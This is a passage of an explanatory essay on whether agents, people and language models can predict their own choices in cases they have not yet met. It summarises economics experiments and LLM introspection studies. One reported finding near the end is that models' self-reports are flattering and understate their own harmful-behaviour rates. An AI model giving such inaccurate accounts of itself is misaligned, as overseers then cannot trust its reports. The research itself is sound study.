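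Ordinary learning agents also have trouble here. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which implements an infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices, cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) on agents that learn the value of each act. When rewards depend on the policy, these agents can settle on a policy only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has adopted it. Taking one box on "full" is not ratifiable, because after the agent adopts that policy, the box is full and taking both looks better by $1,000. If the agent switches to taking both, Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent gets no further experience of what happens on "full".

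## Tests of whether people and language models answer correctly

The simplest way to check an answer about another observation is to wait for that observation. On a "high" morning, someone asks the barometer agent what it would do on "low" and writes down the reply. On the next "low" morning, they watch what it does. If it said "take" but leaves the umbrella, it may have been wrong about its function. But the function may also have changed since, or the second input may have differed from the imagined one. For instance, the agent now remembers the question, so its input is "low, after somebody asked me about this", which its answer didn't cover.

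A match between a person's answer and their later action is ambiguous too, because someone who has said "I'd take the umbrella" may take it just to be consistent. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning one group and observing another, but then they can compare only averages. Suppose half of all people would take the umbrella, half would leave it, and everyone predicts their own action wrongly. Half of the first group say "take" and half of the second group take it, so the test finds no error.

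### The strategy method

Economists have made this comparison many times, mostly for a practical reason. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which a first player could hand the decision to a second. Only 5 of 66 first players did so, so the experimenters would have collected just five decisions if they had waited for second players to get a turn. Instead, they asked all 66 second players what they would do if they got one. This is the *strategy method*, in which people state a move for every situation they might face. Under *direct response*, they choose only when they are in the situation.

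Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. His participants first played a game by direct response, choosing each move when the situation arose. They then wrote a complete strategy for the game, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later studies just ask participants which move they would make in each situation. If a situation arises, the experimenter usually carries out the stated move and pays the players accordingly, so the answer is a plan as much as a prediction. Standard game theory implies that the strategy method and direct response should produce the same moves.

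Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct response. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. A split of 16 to 4 would be unlikely if both results were equally likely (p = 0.007), though Brandts and Charness call this test crude. Counting studies also gives small ones as much weight as large ones, and small studies easily miss real differences. In one of the mixed studies, 8 of 19 people cooperated under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

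The clearest differences between the strategy method and direct response concern punishment. In one game, a player could announce a friendly move and then make an unfriendly one. 28 per cent of second players punished this deception under the strategy method, and 56 per cent did under direct response. In another game, nobody chose in advance to punish a selfish move when punishment cost little, but 42 per cent did so after seeing one. When players divided a sum of ten, about half of those asked in advance would accept an offer of three, but just over a tenth of those who received that offer accepted it.

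Anger is a plausible explanation. If so, people who stated a mild response may have been right about the input they considered, which was a written description of an insult and not a real insult. The strategy method is more reliable for finding out what makes punishment more or less common. Deception roughly doubled the punishment rate under both methods, and no effect of this kind appeared under the strategy method without also appearing under direct response.

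*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* cites later studies that found differences between the two methods. It argues that the methods pose the same strategic problem if their payoffs are the same except for scale and an added constant. This condition concerns only what players are paid, so it can't rule out the effect of anger.

Some experiments in the survey compared the same people's stated and actual choices, which is closer to the test with the barometer agent.

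| Task | How often the two choices differed |
|---|---|
| Insuring a randomly drawn sum of money | 2 of 63 people |
| Accepting or rejecting an offer | 5.9% of decisions |
| Deciding when to stop collecting bids for an article | 8.2% of decisions |
| Cooperating with the next player in a chain | 3 of 31 choices |
| The same, after advice to follow a particular strategy | 8 of 30 choices |
| Returning money to someone who had passed on a coupon | 12 of 80 people |

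These rates probably understate the errors, because changing one's mind cost 4 per cent of the initial money in the coupon game, and a revision had only a 50 per cent chance of taking effect in the offer game. Brandts and Charness note that people may also dislike changing their minds. But some mismatches would occur even if people had perfect insight into their plans. By one estimate, the natural error rate in experimental choices is 15 to 25 per cent. The rate in the coupon game is at the bottom of that range. Of the 12 people who changed their minds in that game, half became more generous and half less.

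The advice in the chain game was to cooperate until someone defected and then defect in return. It produced a more systematic mismatch. People adopted the strategy on paper but often cooperated when it required them to defect.

### Reasoning about cases that may not arise

People can predict their own choice correctly even if that choice is a mistake. Other experiments test whether people choose well when the right choice depends on a case that may not arise.

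Suppose a ball is red with probability 0.7 and otherwise blue. You and two others vote on its colour, and everyone wins if the majority is right. The others know the colour and both vote red if it is red, but if it is blue, each votes blue only half the time. You should vote blue, although red is more likely, because your vote matters only if the other two disagree, which they do only when the ball is blue. Voting blue wins with probability 0.925, and voting red with probability 0.775. To see this, you have to work out, before you have observed any votes, what you would believe if you observed a split vote.

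In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) used a voting experiment to test how people draw inferences from hypothetical events. Depending on the feedback they received, between 50 and 80 per cent of participants did not behave optimally. Esponda and Vespa separated the difficulty of imagining a hypothetical event from the difficulty of learning from it, and traced the mistakes to the second.

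Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked whether people's difficulty comes from the number of cases or from uncertainty about which one is real. They used a game in which a buyer offers a price for a firm without knowing its value. Suppose the firm is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The owner sells if the price is at least the firm's value to the owner. If the buyer offers 20, the owner sells only when the firm is worth 20, so the buyer gains 10 half the time, an average of 5. If the buyer offers 120, the owner always sells, and the buyer loses 90 when the value is 20 and gains 60 when it is 120, an average loss of 15.

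*Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, an earlier draft, describes the version without uncertainty, in which there are two firms, one of each value, and the buyer's price goes to both. The buyer does the same calculations but adds the two results instead of averaging them. According to the online appendices to the 2019 paper, participants named the low value 43 per cent of the time with one uncertain firm and 54 per cent of the time with two firms of known value (43 and 56 per cent in the last ten rounds). Uncertainty therefore makes the task harder even when the arithmetic is otherwise the same, but many people still named some other price without it.

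Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, later studied choices that affect the payoff in only some states. They presented each problem in its standard form and in a "contingent" form that directs attention to the states where the choice matters. Someone who ignores irrelevant states would choose the same in both forms. Participants often chose differently, and the difference accounted for a large part of several well-known anomalies, including overbidding in auctions.

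*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) tests the belief function rather than acts. It compares the beliefs people state for information they might receive with the beliefs they hold after receiving it. The two are equal for an agent that updates by conditioning. A later version of the paper reports that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones. For example, someone with the barometer might put the probability of rain at 0.6 when imagining a "low" reading and at 0.75 when seeing one. An agent that underestimates its reaction in this way could also get A(o′) wrong, since a small error can put the imagined belief on the wrong side of a threshold for acting.

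### A program that can run on both inputs

A *language model* is a program that assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next in a text. Chat services usually pick the next word at random according to these probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should lead to the same reply. A tester can describe a prompt o′ in one session and ask the model how it would reply, then submit o′ itself in another. The second session doesn't include any text from the first, so the model can't adjust its reply to match its prediction.

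A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model computed A(o′). People who say they would take an umbrella on "low" may just be remembering earlier "low" mornings. An observer with the same record could make the same guess.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used such an observer as a control. They asked models about a property of the reply they would give to a hypothetical prompt. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second letter of its reply. The model had to answer without writing out any steps. Without further training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts that the training had not included. The observer was a second model, trained on the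 same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose replies were at issue | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama itself did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

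In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed the function of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour. They trained it on 1,000 replies from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had only been remembering its past behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

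Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own reply internally and then read the property from it. This would explain why they failed on long replies, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when asked whether they would change an answer after a user challenged it. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

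Even on the successful tasks, the models were wrong about half the time. Binder and colleagues point out that running the program on o′ would have given the right answer every time.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

The observer in that experiment may have been too different from the model it observed. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model might predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. They tested 21 models without any special training, including some that differed only in their random starting point. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model gave those sentences. A model's answers fitted the probabilities of similar models better, but they fitted its own probabilities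 no better than similarity predicted.

This is a stronger control than GPT-4o and Llama provide for each other, but it applies to a different task and to models not trained to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts both findings. In its interpretation, models predict themselves better because they can use their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

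Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They say introspection requires a representation *about* the model's internal states, and note that a model could pass Binder's test by simulating its own reply without having such a representation. This objection matters little for the question of what an agent would do on another observation, because an agent that puts o′ through the same steps as a real input has computed A(o′), whether or not it represents those steps as its own.

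Their other criticism matters more here because it concerns questions that already contain the answer. In one experiment by other researchers, a prompt contradicted something a model had learned, for instance by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of the two claims dominated in its internal processing. In one such test, it chose among three categories and was right 48 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only numerical codes for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57 per cent of the time. The model therefore didn't need any access to its own processing to do as well as it did.

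Several results from 2026 favour self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models tasks such as predicting the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in their own reply. Accuracy on that task ranged from 38 to 60 per cent. Across all tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had no record of the target's behaviour, and the comparison didn't control for similarity, so it doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped to predict its other answers more than an explanation by a model from another family did. This result doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' explanation either.

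Naphade and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's immediate answers to ethical dilemmas with the answers it gave after reasoning. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would answer after reasoning. These predictions were much closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were. The model seemed to have some information about what it would conclude after reasoning.

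Other tests have been less favourable. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge whether a sentence was generated at a low or high temperature. According to the overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models judged their own sentences no more accurately than those of other models. Another overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

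In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, that is, whether A(o) and A(o′) are the same. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. Both predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but with the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten.

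Accuracy alone can be misleading on such questions, because if edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how far a model improves on the best fixed guess. Current models do somewhat better than that guess, and training improved the overall scores of three model families. But the improvement didn't consistently depend on a model's access to its own workings, so some of it may come from a better general understanding of how models respond to edits.

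### Single replies and general tendencies

The most extensive negative result concerns the broader question of whether models can predict how often they will behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations from six companies and laboratories for such predictions and compared them with measured rates, using nine sets of tests. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

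| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's report about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
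| Other models' reports about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI systems in general. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, the rates models gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for a generic agent. The most capable models did not do detectably better, although the data could not rule out a modest improvement.

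This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who asked about one reply to one prompt, whereas a rate summarizes the function over many inputs. An agent whose barometer has a million positions could work out what it would do at any one of them without knowing at what share of them it would take the umbrella. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation. A model computes a single reply while processing the prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that reply. But it doesn't compute its general rate of giving in to pressure in any single step, so it has to learn that rate as a separate fact.

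A fact that a model has learned about its own behaviour can also go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models' new predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when a model learned to explain its behaviour, its explanations fitted its current behaviour better than the original model's behaviour, even though the training examples came from the original. A second model trained to explain the first model's behaviour did so less well than the first model did. Whether a self-report stays accurate as the function changes may therefore depend on whether the model computes the answer afresh or recalls what it learned in training.
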